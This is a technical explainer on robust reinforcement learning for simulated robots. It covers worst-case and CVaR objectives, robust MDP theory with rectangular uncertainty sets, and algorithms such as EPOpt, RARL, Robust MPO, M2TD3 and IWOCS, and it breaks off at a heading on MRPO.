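# Robust reinforcement learning under shifted environment parameters: optimising the worst case or inferring the hidden task

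## The problem: a policy meets an environment it was not trained on

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In robotics, most of this trial and error happens in a simulator, because a physical robot is slow, expensive and easy to break. But a simulator only approximates the world, and quantities such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction will differ slightly from their real values. The resulting loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Robust reinforcement learning under shifted environment parameters is the study of how to train a policy, the rule that picks the actions, so that it still works when such quantities change.

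Researchers have two main approaches to this problem. Some train the policy to do as well as possible in the worst environment it might plausibly meet. Others give the policy a memory and train it in many environments, so that it can work out from experience which one it is in.

### A one-legged robot and its return

In the Hopper, a standard test task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as it can. *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains the robot with its density between 750 and 1,250 in the simulator's units and friction between 0.5 and 1.1. These two numbers form the environment parameter p. They vary from one episode (one run of the task) to the next, and the robot has no sensor for either.

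Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step t, the policy π takes the state s as input (for the Hopper, joint angles and speeds) and picks an action a (how hard to drive each joint). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a), and the policy receives a reward r. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The return of an episode is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1.

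The transition function depends on the parameter p and is written T(s′|s, a, p). For example, the same push in the same pose moves a light robot further than a heavy one. Each value of p therefore defines a separate MDP, but all of these MDPs share the same states, actions and rewards. Jiang and colleagues write η(π|p) for the expected return of policy π in environment p. The expectation is over chance events within an episode, with p fixed.

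A policy can have a high η(π|p) at one value of p and a very low one at a nearby value. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate Hopper policies on torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 and tested each over a range of masses. The robot fell over when it tried to move forward, even if its torso mass differed only slightly from the one used in training. This did not surprise them, since deep neural networks are very good at exploiting any regularities in a simulator.

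### The average, the worst case and CVaR

Once p can vary, the quality of a policy is a function of p. To compare policies, we must first reduce each one's function to a single number. Two ways of doing this dominate the field.

- **Average return:** max over π of E[η(π|p)], where p follows a stated distribution P.
- **Worst-case return:** max over π of min η(π|p), where the minimum runs over every p in a stated set, the uncertainty set.

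Optimising the average requires a distribution over environments, so someone has to specify how likely a slippery floor is. Optimising the worst case requires only the set of possible environments, and a one-in-a-million floor counts as much as an everyday one. The minimum is taken after the policy is fixed, so the worst environment can differ from one policy to another. A policy that pushes off hard may fail on slippery floors, while one that pushes off gently may do worst with a heavy body.

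Both ideas are older than deep learning. The worst-case rule is the maximin criterion, which Abraham Wald brought into statistics in the 1940s. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount that control engineers averaged over uncertain systems in stochastic robust control and guarded against the worst case with H-infinity control.

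Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the mean over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which here are environments, each with its expected return. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average return over the environments whose return does not exceed the α-quantile. With α = 1 this is the plain average over the set, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the max-min objective. For a finite sample of N environments, CVaR is the mean of the lowest αN returns, with αN rounded down.

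An invented example with ten equally likely environments shows how much the choice of α matters. Each row lists one policy's returns from lowest to highest, so a column may represent different environments for the two policies.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
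| Policy B | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

From these returns follow the CVaR values:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | 900 | 1,400 | 1,675 | 1,860 | 2,400 |
| Policy B | 1,500 | 1,550 | 1,600 | 1,650 | 1,700 | 1,900 |

Policy A scores 500 points higher than policy B on average but 1,200 points lower in the worst case. The ranking flips between α = 0.3 and α = 0.4. Someone who runs a thousand cheap robots and can pick up the ones that fall would want A, but someone with one expensive robot near people would probably want B.

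CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean return over the worst tenth of environments, so with ten environments it is the minimum. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 environments at a time and reported the mean return over the worst ten, which can obscure one disastrous result if the other nine are tolerable. No finite test can establish the true minimum over a continuous range of masses and frictions. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) approximates it by running 30 episodes at each of a list of parameter values. It reports the lowest of the resulting scores as the worst case and their mean as the average.

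### Domain randomisation

The most common way to prepare a policy for an unknown p is domain randomisation, which Fujinami and colleagues call the standard approach to robustness for robot policies trained in simulation. An engineer chooses which parameters to vary and a distribution P over them. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a new p from P. The policy runs in that environment for the episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the rewards. The objective is the average return under P.

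The choice of parameters to vary depends on the task. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) lists masses, geometries and scaling factors as typical choices for simulations of movement. Some older methods drew one batch of environments and kept it throughout training, but drawing new ones at each episode exposes the policy to far more of the distribution. The simulator still has to be roughly right before it is randomised. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers first calibrate it against the physical system so that the randomised versions cover real-world variation.

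A small experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) suggests how much randomising the simulator's parameters during training can help. Two policies learned to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters, while the other trained in a simulator that rescaled mass, inertia and motor response times by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 every ten episodes. The randomised policy scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428), but across 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters it averaged about 643, against about 440 for the fixed-parameter policy. Test scores varied a good deal within each group, by about 232 either way for the randomised policy and 176 for the fixed-parameter one. The averages don't show how either policy performed in its worst environment.

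Randomising everything widely is not a safe solution either. A wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also makes the learning problem harder and may make the policy more cautious.

### What the policy cannot see

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) observes that in most work on domain randomisation, the policy is not given the p that the simulator has drawn. A classical theorem guarantees that in a single MDP, some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that also remembers the past. This guarantee no longer holds when p is hidden and varies between episodes.

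*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows the reason with a construction. Let the full state be the pair (p, s), where p is drawn at random at the start of the episode and then stays fixed, and s changes according to the transition function for p. The pair satisfies the Markov property, so this is again an MDP, but the policy observes only s. A task in which the policy observes only part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Chen and colleagues call it a latent MDP when the hidden part is the identity of the environment, and they note that its best policy generally depends on history.

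The Hopper can have the same pose and speed on a rough floor and a slippery one, but it needs a different push on each. It can tell the floors apart by how far its foot slid after the last push.

In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, a controller must keep a number x near zero. x evolves as xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where u is the control and the hidden parameter a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10 per cent per step. A linear controller without memory, uₜ = k·xₜ, shrinks x only if |a + k| < 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no k works for both. But the rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, which uses only the previous value, stabilises both systems, and x eventually shrinks by about 15 per cent per step in each. The previous value has the same sign as the present one when a is positive and the opposite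 sign when a is negative, so the control pushes x towards zero in both cases, even though the rule doesn't estimate a.

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. A history-dependent policy can also use past observations, actions and rewards, and is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from step to step. Because a history-dependent policy can ignore its history, the best one is at least as good as the best memoryless one, both on average and in the worst case, but training may not find it. Experimenters often add an oracle policy, which is given p, for comparison. The best possible oracle sets an upper bound on performance, because a policy that must infer p cannot do better than one that receives it from the start. A trained oracle may fall short of this bound.

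*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) separates robustness to changed dynamics from robustness to perturbed observations and actions. This report covers only changed dynamics. The Hopper's sensors report its joint angles correctly but don't report the density or the friction. An attacker who tampers with the sensor readings poses a different problem, because the history would no longer be reliable evidence. Randomised textures and lighting, common in work with cameras, are also out of scope because they change what the robot sees but not its physics.

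### Two objectives, two kinds of policy

The objective and the policy class can be chosen independently, which gives four combinations. Researchers have published work on each.

| | Memoryless policy | History-dependent policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Average return** | Plain domain randomisation | Recurrent policy with domain randomisation |
| **Worst-case return, or CVaR at small α** | EPOpt, MRPO | SIRSA |

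Methods that optimise the worst case mostly fall in the lower left. EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, optimises CVaR to find a policy that performs well without knowing p, and MRPO, by Jiang and colleagues, is designed to raise the worst-case return along with the average. Both use memoryless policies. Ni and colleagues note that most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning treats the problem as an MDP, which leaves no role for memory. Their own recurrent policy belongs in the upper right, where inference-based methods usually fall. It trains on average return over many environments and has to infer the hidden density and friction.

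The other two cells get less attention as approaches in their own right. Plain domain randomisation with a memoryless policy is mainly a baseline, for instance in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which train it with the widely used algorithm PPO. In the lower-right cell, Xie and colleagues' SIRSA method uses the history to narrow the set of possible environments, then optimises CVaR over those that remain.

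The two schools are in opposite corners of the table. An experiment that compares a recurrent policy trained on the average with a memoryless policy trained for the worst case changes both the objective and the policy class, and often the learning algorithm as well. If the recurrent policy performs better, its memory may be the reason, but the result alone cannot establish that. Isolating the effect of memory requires comparing policies within one row of the table and using the same learning algorithm for each.

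## Robust Markov decision processes: the formal case for planning against the worst

Engineers often have no distribution over environments that they trust. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft controller that must cope with a range of masses, geometries and weather. An engineer may know the limits of that range without knowing how often each combination will occur. Good average performance also doesn't help the people on an aircraft that crashes. A policy that infers its environment from experience has to act before it has any, so it may fail before it adapts. Advocates of worst-case planning therefore want a policy whose return stays above a known level in every environment of a stated set, from the first step.

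*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build the set from data by estimating each transition probability from observed transitions and allowing a margin of error around it, wider where there are fewer observations. If the resulting set contains the true environment with probability 95 per cent, the policy with the best worst-case return over the set will achieve at least its worst-case return in the true environment with probability 95 per cent or more. This guarantee doesn't depend on which environments within the set are more likely.

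### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

A robust MDP has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but it has a set U of possible transition functions, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single one. The objective is the worst-case return, which is the policy's minimum expected return over all transition functions T in U. Researchers often picture an adversary who knows the policy and picks the T that gives it the lowest return.

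Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied such problems in 1973. The modern theory began in 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed that dynamic programming can solve them if U has a structure called rectangularity. This assumption has two common versions.

- **Rectangularity per state and action (sa-rectangularity):** U consists of a separate set U(s, a) of next-state distributions for each state and action, and the adversary may combine any choice from one with any choice from another.
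- **Rectangularity per state (s-rectangularity):** U consists of a separate set U(s) for each state. A choice from U(s) fixes the next-state distributions for all actions in s together, so the distribution for one action can limit the distribution for another.

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Yann Le Tallec and, independently, Wolfram Wiesemann and others (2013) introduced s-rectangularity to limit the adversary's power. In an inventory problem from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025), a shop orders stock each day and the adversary picks the distribution of customer demand. Under s-rectangularity, demand may depend on the shop's current stock but not on today's order. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary can make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, although real customers have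 no reason to behave this way.

Whether randomising can help the policy also depends on the type of rectangularity. An s-rectangular adversary must choose its distributions for all actions in a state before it sees which action the policy takes, so randomising may help. Against an sa-rectangular adversary, a deterministic policy is enough.

### The robust Bellman operator

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP through the value V(s), the best expected return from state s onwards. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

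V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats. Updating one state in this way is a backup.

Now let the transition function vary within an sa-rectangular set. After the policy picks action a in state s, the adversary picks a next-state distribution q from U(s, a). This pick leaves the adversary's options in every other state open, so from s′ onwards both players face the same problem as if the episode had started there. The future is worth V(s′) regardless of what came before, and the adversary only has to minimise over a single step. This gives the robust Bellman operator L:

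(LV)(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s, a) of Σ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For an s-rectangular set, the maximum is over action probabilities and the minimum is over the joint choices in U(s). Robust value iteration applies L repeatedly.

The iteration converges because L is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose V and W differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed a and q, the two sums differ by at most γd, because both average over the same next states with the same weights. Minimising over q and then maximising over a cannot widen this gap, so LV and LW also differ by at most γd. L therefore has exactly one fixed point, V\*, and each sweep over the states shrinks the distance to it by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. However, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov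 Decision Processes* (2023) notes that evaluating the operator, which every sweep requires, can take too much computation for practical use.

As Grand-Clément points out, the proof does not use rectangularity. Rectangularity is needed to interpret V\* as the worst-case return. L minimises separately in every state, and in a rectangular set a single transition function can attain all of these minima at once. For other sets there may be no such function. L then gives the answer for a larger, rectangular set that contains U, so V\* is only a lower bound on the return that a policy could guarantee over U. L still exists and contracts without rectangularity, so *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is, strictly speaking, too strong in stating that contractive Bellman operators do not exist in that case.

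Nor is there a weaker assumption that would always do. Grand-Clément proves that for a closed convex set, V\* is correct for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

### One backup with numbers

Suppose a walking robot can move quickly or slowly, and the discount factor is 0.9. After its next step it will be either upright, with a value of 10, or fallen, with a value of 0. Moving quickly earns a reward of 1, and moving slowly earns 0. For each speed, the engineer has a best estimate of the probability of falling, called the nominal value, and a range that must contain the true probability.

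| | Reward | Fall probability: nominal | Fall probability: range | Nominal value of the action | Worst-case value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |

The ordinary backup chooses to move fast and gives the state a value of 9.1. The robust backup chooses to move slowly and gives it 8.1. Only the upper ends of the ranges affect the robust result. If the engineer could show that the probability of a fall when moving fast is at most 21 per cent, the robust backup would also choose to move fast.

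Maximising the average can also favour moving slowly. If the fall probabilities were uniformly distributed over their ranges, moving fast would be worth 8.425 on average and moving slowly 8.55. If the average for moving slowly stays at 8.55, moving fast has the higher average only when its mean fall probability is below about 0.16.

### Static and dynamic adversaries

The adversary so far has been dynamic, meaning that it picks a distribution at every step and may pick differently when the robot returns to the same state. A static adversary picks one transition function before the episode starts and keeps it throughout. The static version matches the problem of hidden parameters more closely, since a robot's mass rarely changes during a walk. A dynamic adversary can imitate a static one by repeating its choices, so it can do at least as much damage.

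An adversary that can change the environment during an episode can do no more harm than one that must fix it in advance, provided the policy is memoryless and the uncertainty set U is rectangular. Once the policy is fixed, the first adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which its actions are the transition distributions it may pick in each state and its rewards are the policy's with the sign reversed. As in any MDP, some memoryless rule is optimal. Such a rule assigns one distribution to each state and action, and rectangularity ensures that the combination belongs to U, so the rule amounts to a single fixed environment. Iyengar proved this equivalence in 2005. Researchers can therefore solve the dynamic problem, where the environment may change, with the Bellman operator and use the answer for the static one, as long as they consider only memoryless policies.

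A dynamic adversary, which can react to the past, is sometimes more realistic than a static one. Wang and colleagues consider systems with hidden variables that the simulator leaves out. To the controller, such a system seems to behave differently from one moment to the next, and a dynamic adversary covers this case. A static adversary is the better model if the real environment is an MDP with the same states as the simulator but different transition probabilities.

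### When dynamic programming gives the right answer

The equivalence above assumes a memoryless policy. Wang and colleagues worked out what happens when the controller or the adversary may use more information. A history-dependent player uses everything that has happened so far, a Markov player uses the current state and the time step, and a time-homogeneous player uses only the current state. This report calls a time-homogeneous controller a memoryless policy and a time-homogeneous adversary a static one. For each of the nine pairings of controller and adversary, Wang and colleagues ask whether the solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the best worst-case return that the controller can guarantee, for every distribution of starting states.

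| Uncertainty set | Controller's actions | Pairings where dynamic programming holds | Pairings where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Randomised or deterministic | All 9 | None |
| s-rectangular, convex | Randomised | All 9 | None |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Randomised | 7 | History-dependent or Markov controller against a static adversary |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | 6 | Every pairing in which the controller uses more information than the adversary |

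Dynamic programming holds in every row for the six pairings in which the adversary has at least as much information as the controller. Wherever it holds, a memoryless policy can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable worst-case return, and that policy can be obtained from the Bellman equation.

The failures arise mostly because the controller can learn. In one counterexample, the controller chooses between two actions in a starting state. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward −1, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides which action is the good one. The robust Bellman equation gives the starting state a value of 0, because a memoryless policy can do no better than toss a coin every time. But a static adversary cannot change its decision, so a controller with memory can toss a coin on the first visit, see which state it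 reaches, and choose correctly from then on. This guarantees an expected return of γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 when γ = 0.9.

If the set were convex, the adversary could also pick the even mixture, in which each action leads to the good state half the time. The agent would then learn nothing useful from the first visit, and the value would be 0 with or without memory. This is why dynamic programming works again when the set is convex, as the second row of the table shows.

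The Bellman equation can fail even when the controller does not remember its full history. In a second counterexample, the controller knows only the state and the time step. It takes one action at the first step, the other at the second, and then randomises between them in fixed proportions. With a discount factor of 0.8, this guarantees a value of 1.2, while the Bellman equation gives 1. In a third counterexample, the controller is not allowed to randomise, so it bases a later action on the outcome of a random event early in the episode. Remembering that outcome helps even though it reveals nothing about the adversary.

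Physical parameters generally produce uncertainty sets that are not convex. Here, an even mixture of a rough floor and a slippery one is a floor that switches between the two at random at every step, not one of medium friction. A set of real floors doesn't contain such a mixture. The favourable second row therefore doesn't cover a robot on an unknown floor, whether or not its uncertainty set is rectangular.

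### One friction coefficient for the whole floor

Uncertainty sets over physical parameters usually aren't rectangular. The Hopper's density and friction, for example, affect the transition probabilities in every state. An adversary that picks a low friction for one state has picked it for all of them, whereas rectangularity would let it choose separately for each. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) accordingly describe the sets of physical parameters in *RRLS*, their suite of simulated robot tasks for testing robust algorithms, as non-rectangular.

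In an invented example, a robot crosses a gap in two movements, a push-off and a landing. On a slippery floor it falls at the push-off with probability 0.3 and at the landing with probability 0.1. On a rough floor its foot tends to catch, and the two probabilities are swapped. The robot therefore gets across with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on either floor. A rectangular adversary makes the floor slippery for the push-off and rough for the landing, which lowers the probability of success to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even though no such floor is in the set. If a detour succeeded with probability 0.55 on both floors, planning with the robust Bellman operator would select the detour, although jumping is more likely to succeed on either floor.

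A shared parameter can also make the best action in a state depend on where the episode might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states, and its worst value for one state is the opposite of its worst value for the other. If the episode always starts in the second state, the best policy takes the first action there every time. If the episode is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy takes that action only half the time. A method that computes one best choice per state therefore cannot be right for both starting distributions.

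The harm from assuming rectangularity depends on whether the worst parameter value differs between states. If less friction were worse everywhere, the adversary would choose the lowest friction in every state anyway, and the rectangular answer would be correct. Some more general uncertainty sets rely on this, such as r-rectangular sets, in which a limited number of independent factors drive the transitions across many states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that a policy's worst-case return over an r-rectangular set can be computed from the larger sa-rectangular set around it, even though the states share their uncertainty. This result requires an assumption about the form of the rewards, which s-rectangularity does not.

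### How hard the general problem is

Without any such structure, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and others. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a network of n points joined by one-way links has a closed tour that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

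The construction turns each point of the network into a state. The policy has only one action, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting state. The uncertainty set contains all transition functions that follow the links and for which the probabilities of entering each state, summed over all states, equal 1. The adversary tries to keep the process away from the starting state for as long as possible. The condition on entering probabilities limits the average time between visits to at most n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). It reaches this minimum only if the process comes back after exactly n steps every time, which requires the network to have a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that could compute worst-case returns for all such sets would therefore also solve the tour problem.

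The set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise describes the general robust problem as strongly NP-hard even for convex sets. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *ADARL*, credit Wiesemann and others with showing that the best policy may also have to be non-stationary, meaning that its choice in a given state can change during an episode.

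These results concern the hardest kind of uncertainty set, and the sets used for robots are usually simpler. The set in the proof has roughly as many free parameters as the network has links, while the sets in RRLS have at most three. With two or three parameters, an engineer can run a fixed policy on a grid of values and see where it does worst. Finding the policy with the best worst-case performance on that grid is still difficult, because using the Bellman operator may solve the wrong problem and the best policy may need memory.

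### IWOCS: solving one fixed environment at a time

Most deep-learning methods for robust control train a policy against an adversary that changes the environment during the episode. Zouitine and colleagues argue for going back to a static adversary. Their method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), trains in one fixed environment after another, using ordinary reinforcement learning each time.

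The justification has two steps. For memoryless policies and an sa-rectangular set, the static and dynamic problems have the same solution. For such sets it also doesn't matter who moves first:

max over π of min over T of the return = min over T of max over π of the return.

On the right-hand side, the adversary first picks an environment, and the policy is then chosen to maximise return there. The robust value is therefore the lowest optimal return among the environments the adversary can pick. In principle, one could find it by solving these environments as ordinary MDPs and comparing their optimal returns.

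IWOCS searches for this environment as follows.

1. It trains an optimal policy for one environment and learns the function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
2. It gives each action the lowest Q that any environment solved so far assigns to it, and forms a candidate policy that picks the action with the highest such score.
3. It searches the full uncertainty set for the environment where this candidate does worst.
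4. If the return there matches the candidate's own score at the start of the episode, it stops. Otherwise it solves the new environment, adds it to the list and returns to the second step.

The scores can only fall as the list grows, and they never fall below the robust value, so they must converge, but they may converge to a value that is too high if the search misses the worst-case environment. In a test on a small grid, wind blows the walker back in three corridors, and a single parameter with 25 possible values sets its strength in all of them. The basic version of IWOCS found the worst case after two iterations and reached the same value as robust value iteration. The set is not rectangular, but stronger wind causes more frequent setbacks in every corridor, so sharing one parameter should do little harm here.

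The IWOCS experiments on simulated robots used SAC to train a policy in each environment and either an evolutionary search or a grid to choose the next environment. They compared IWOCS with methods including domain randomisation and M2TD3, a deep-learning method that trains one policy against an adversary, on 11 combinations of robot and uncertainty set with two or three unknown parameters each. On a scale where a policy trained in a single environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the grid version of IWOCS had a mean worst-case score of 2.04, against 0.70 for domain randomisation. Two Hopper scores, 6.52 and 4.94, raise the mean considerably, and the median is 1.18. The grid version had the best worst-case score in 7 of the 11 combinations, but scored below 0.3 on the four-legged Ant. Its average return was higher than that of both M2TD3 and domain randomisation in every combination except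 the two with the Ant.

The theory does not fully account for these results. Both steps of the justification assume a rectangular set, and Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the sets in their robot experiments are not rectangular. The comparison also mixes learning algorithms, with SAC for IWOCS and TD3 for the domain-randomisation baseline, and the competing methods' scores come from an earlier publication.

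The deep-learning version is not strictly memoryless either. Before it uses the Q-function from one of its training environments, it checks whether a model of that environment correctly predicts the current state from the previous state and action. If none of the models does, it switches to a policy trained with domain randomisation. The check is meant to avoid relying on a Q-function in states its training did not cover. But a model of a heavy robot will also make poor predictions for a light one, so the check gives some information about which environment the robot is in, and this may account for part of IWOCS's advantage.

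## Algorithms that train a policy for its worst environments

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no computer can apply the robust Bellman operator to every state. Deep-learning methods approximate the worst case with neural networks. IWOCS does this by solving one fixed environment after another. The methods in this section instead train a single memoryless policy throughout and keep steering its training towards conditions in which it does badly. They differ in what they require from the simulator and in how they search for those conditions.

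### EPOpt: training on the worst tenth

EPOpt, from 2016, requires a simulator with adjustable parameters and a distribution over those parameters. In each iteration, Rajeswaran and colleagues draw 240 parameter values and run the policy for one episode in each of the resulting environments. They keep only the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns. TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, then updates the policy on those episodes. With α = 0.1, each update uses 24 of the 240 episodes.

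Training only on failures can make learning unstable, because these algorithms make the actions from high-return episodes more likely and a batch of failures contains few such episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues had this problem at small α and solved it by training on all episodes for the first 100 iterations, then using the chosen α for the last 100.

In their Hopper experiments, the policy trained with α = 0.5 had a mean return of 3,122 and a tenth percentile of 1,196 over a grid of test environments. Reducing α to 0.1 lowered the mean by 2 per cent, to 3,063, but more than doubled the tenth percentile, to 2,848. Reducing it further to 0.05 lowered both figures, to 2,889 and 2,633.

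EPOpt ranks episodes rather than environments, so with one episode per environment, a low return may reflect an unlucky start in an easy environment. In a second stage, the algorithm uses data from the target robot to update the distribution over parameters. In a simulated test where the target was far from the initial distribution, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, while TRPO starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000.

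### RARL: an opponent that pushes the robot

An engineer may not know which simulator parameters are wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) avoids listing them by treating every modelling error as an unexpected force. For example, if the floor has more friction than in the simulator, the effect is like an extra force on the foot opposing its motion.

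RARL trains a second neural network, the adversary, to apply forces at chosen points on the robot, such as the Hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The policy learns for several iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed policy, and the two phases repeat. The limit on the force plays a role similar to α in EPOpt, because a stronger adversary produces worse episodes. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case no policy can do the task.

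The adversary picks a new force at every step. Against the Hopper, it learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air and to reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. Mass and the friction coefficient stayed fixed during training. When Pinto and colleagues changed them afterwards, RARL's policies kept more of their return than policies trained with TRPO and no adversary. They did not compare RARL with domain randomisation, so the experiment does not show whether a learned adversary is better than random variation.

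### Robust MPO: a minimum inside the value estimate

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, replace this target with

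r + γ min over k of Q(s′ₖ, a′ₖ),

where s′ₖ is the next state that simulator k produces from the same s and a. This applies the robust Bellman operator, with an uncertainty set of three simulators, to one sampled step at a time. They built the target into an existing algorithm called MPO. The policy collects its experience in a single unperturbed simulator, and the other simulators only compute alternative next states. The method therefore requires simulators that can start from any given state.

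The robust version scored higher than ordinary MPO on all nine tasks in test environments outside the training set. It also beat domain randomisation over the same three environments on the two tasks where Mankowitz and colleagues tested that method. A milder variant, which averages over the three next states instead of taking the worst, improved on ordinary MPO in eight of the nine tasks but never beat the robust version.

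Robust MPO takes a new minimum at every step, so it guards against a pendulum whose length changes from one step to the next. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of the three simulators. In one experiment, the training pendulums were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long and the test pendulums were 1.5 to 1.7 metres long. Replacing the 1.2-metre training pendulum with a longer one improved the test results.

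### M2TD3: moving the parameter downhill

M2TD3 has a static adversary, which suits parameters that stay fixed for an episode. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, who introduced it in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, give the critic the environment parameter as a third input. The critic then estimates Q(s, a, p), and its slope with respect to p shows which change in friction or mass would hurt the policy. Training repeats three steps:

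1. Draw a parameter p, run the policy in that environment for an episode, and store every transition together with its p.
2. Update the critic on the stored transitions with the ordinary target for their p.
3. Change the policy slightly to raise Q(s, π(s), p̂), where p̂ is the current guess at the worst parameter, and at the same time change p̂ slightly to lower it.

Only the critic receives p, so the policy can run on a robot whose parameters are unknown.

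The critic's estimate may have several low points as p varies, and a single p̂ can get stuck in one. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and trains the policy against whichever is currently the worst. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum task with unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of about 100.

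M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of 19 tasks, but domain randomisation had the higher average return on 13 of the 19. Domain randomisation also had the higher worst-case return on both tasks with deliberately small uncertainty sets. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little across the set, raising the average also raises the minimum, and that max-min training is more likely to settle on a poor policy.

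The M2TD3 experiments also show that guarding against a dynamic adversary can lower worst-case performance when the real parameter is fixed. M3DDPG, a method originally designed for several interacting agents, assumes that the worst parameter can change at every step. On 17 of the 19 tasks, its worst-case return was lower than that of a version of M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What makes conditions bad | How often they can change |
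|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | A distribution over parameters | Discarding all but the worst episodes | Once per episode |
| RARL | Points where forces act and a force limit | Learned forces | Every step |
| Robust MPO | A few perturbed simulators | The worst of their next states | Every step |
| M2TD3 | A range for each parameter | A search over parameter values | Once per episode |

### MRPO: a bound that links the average to the worst case

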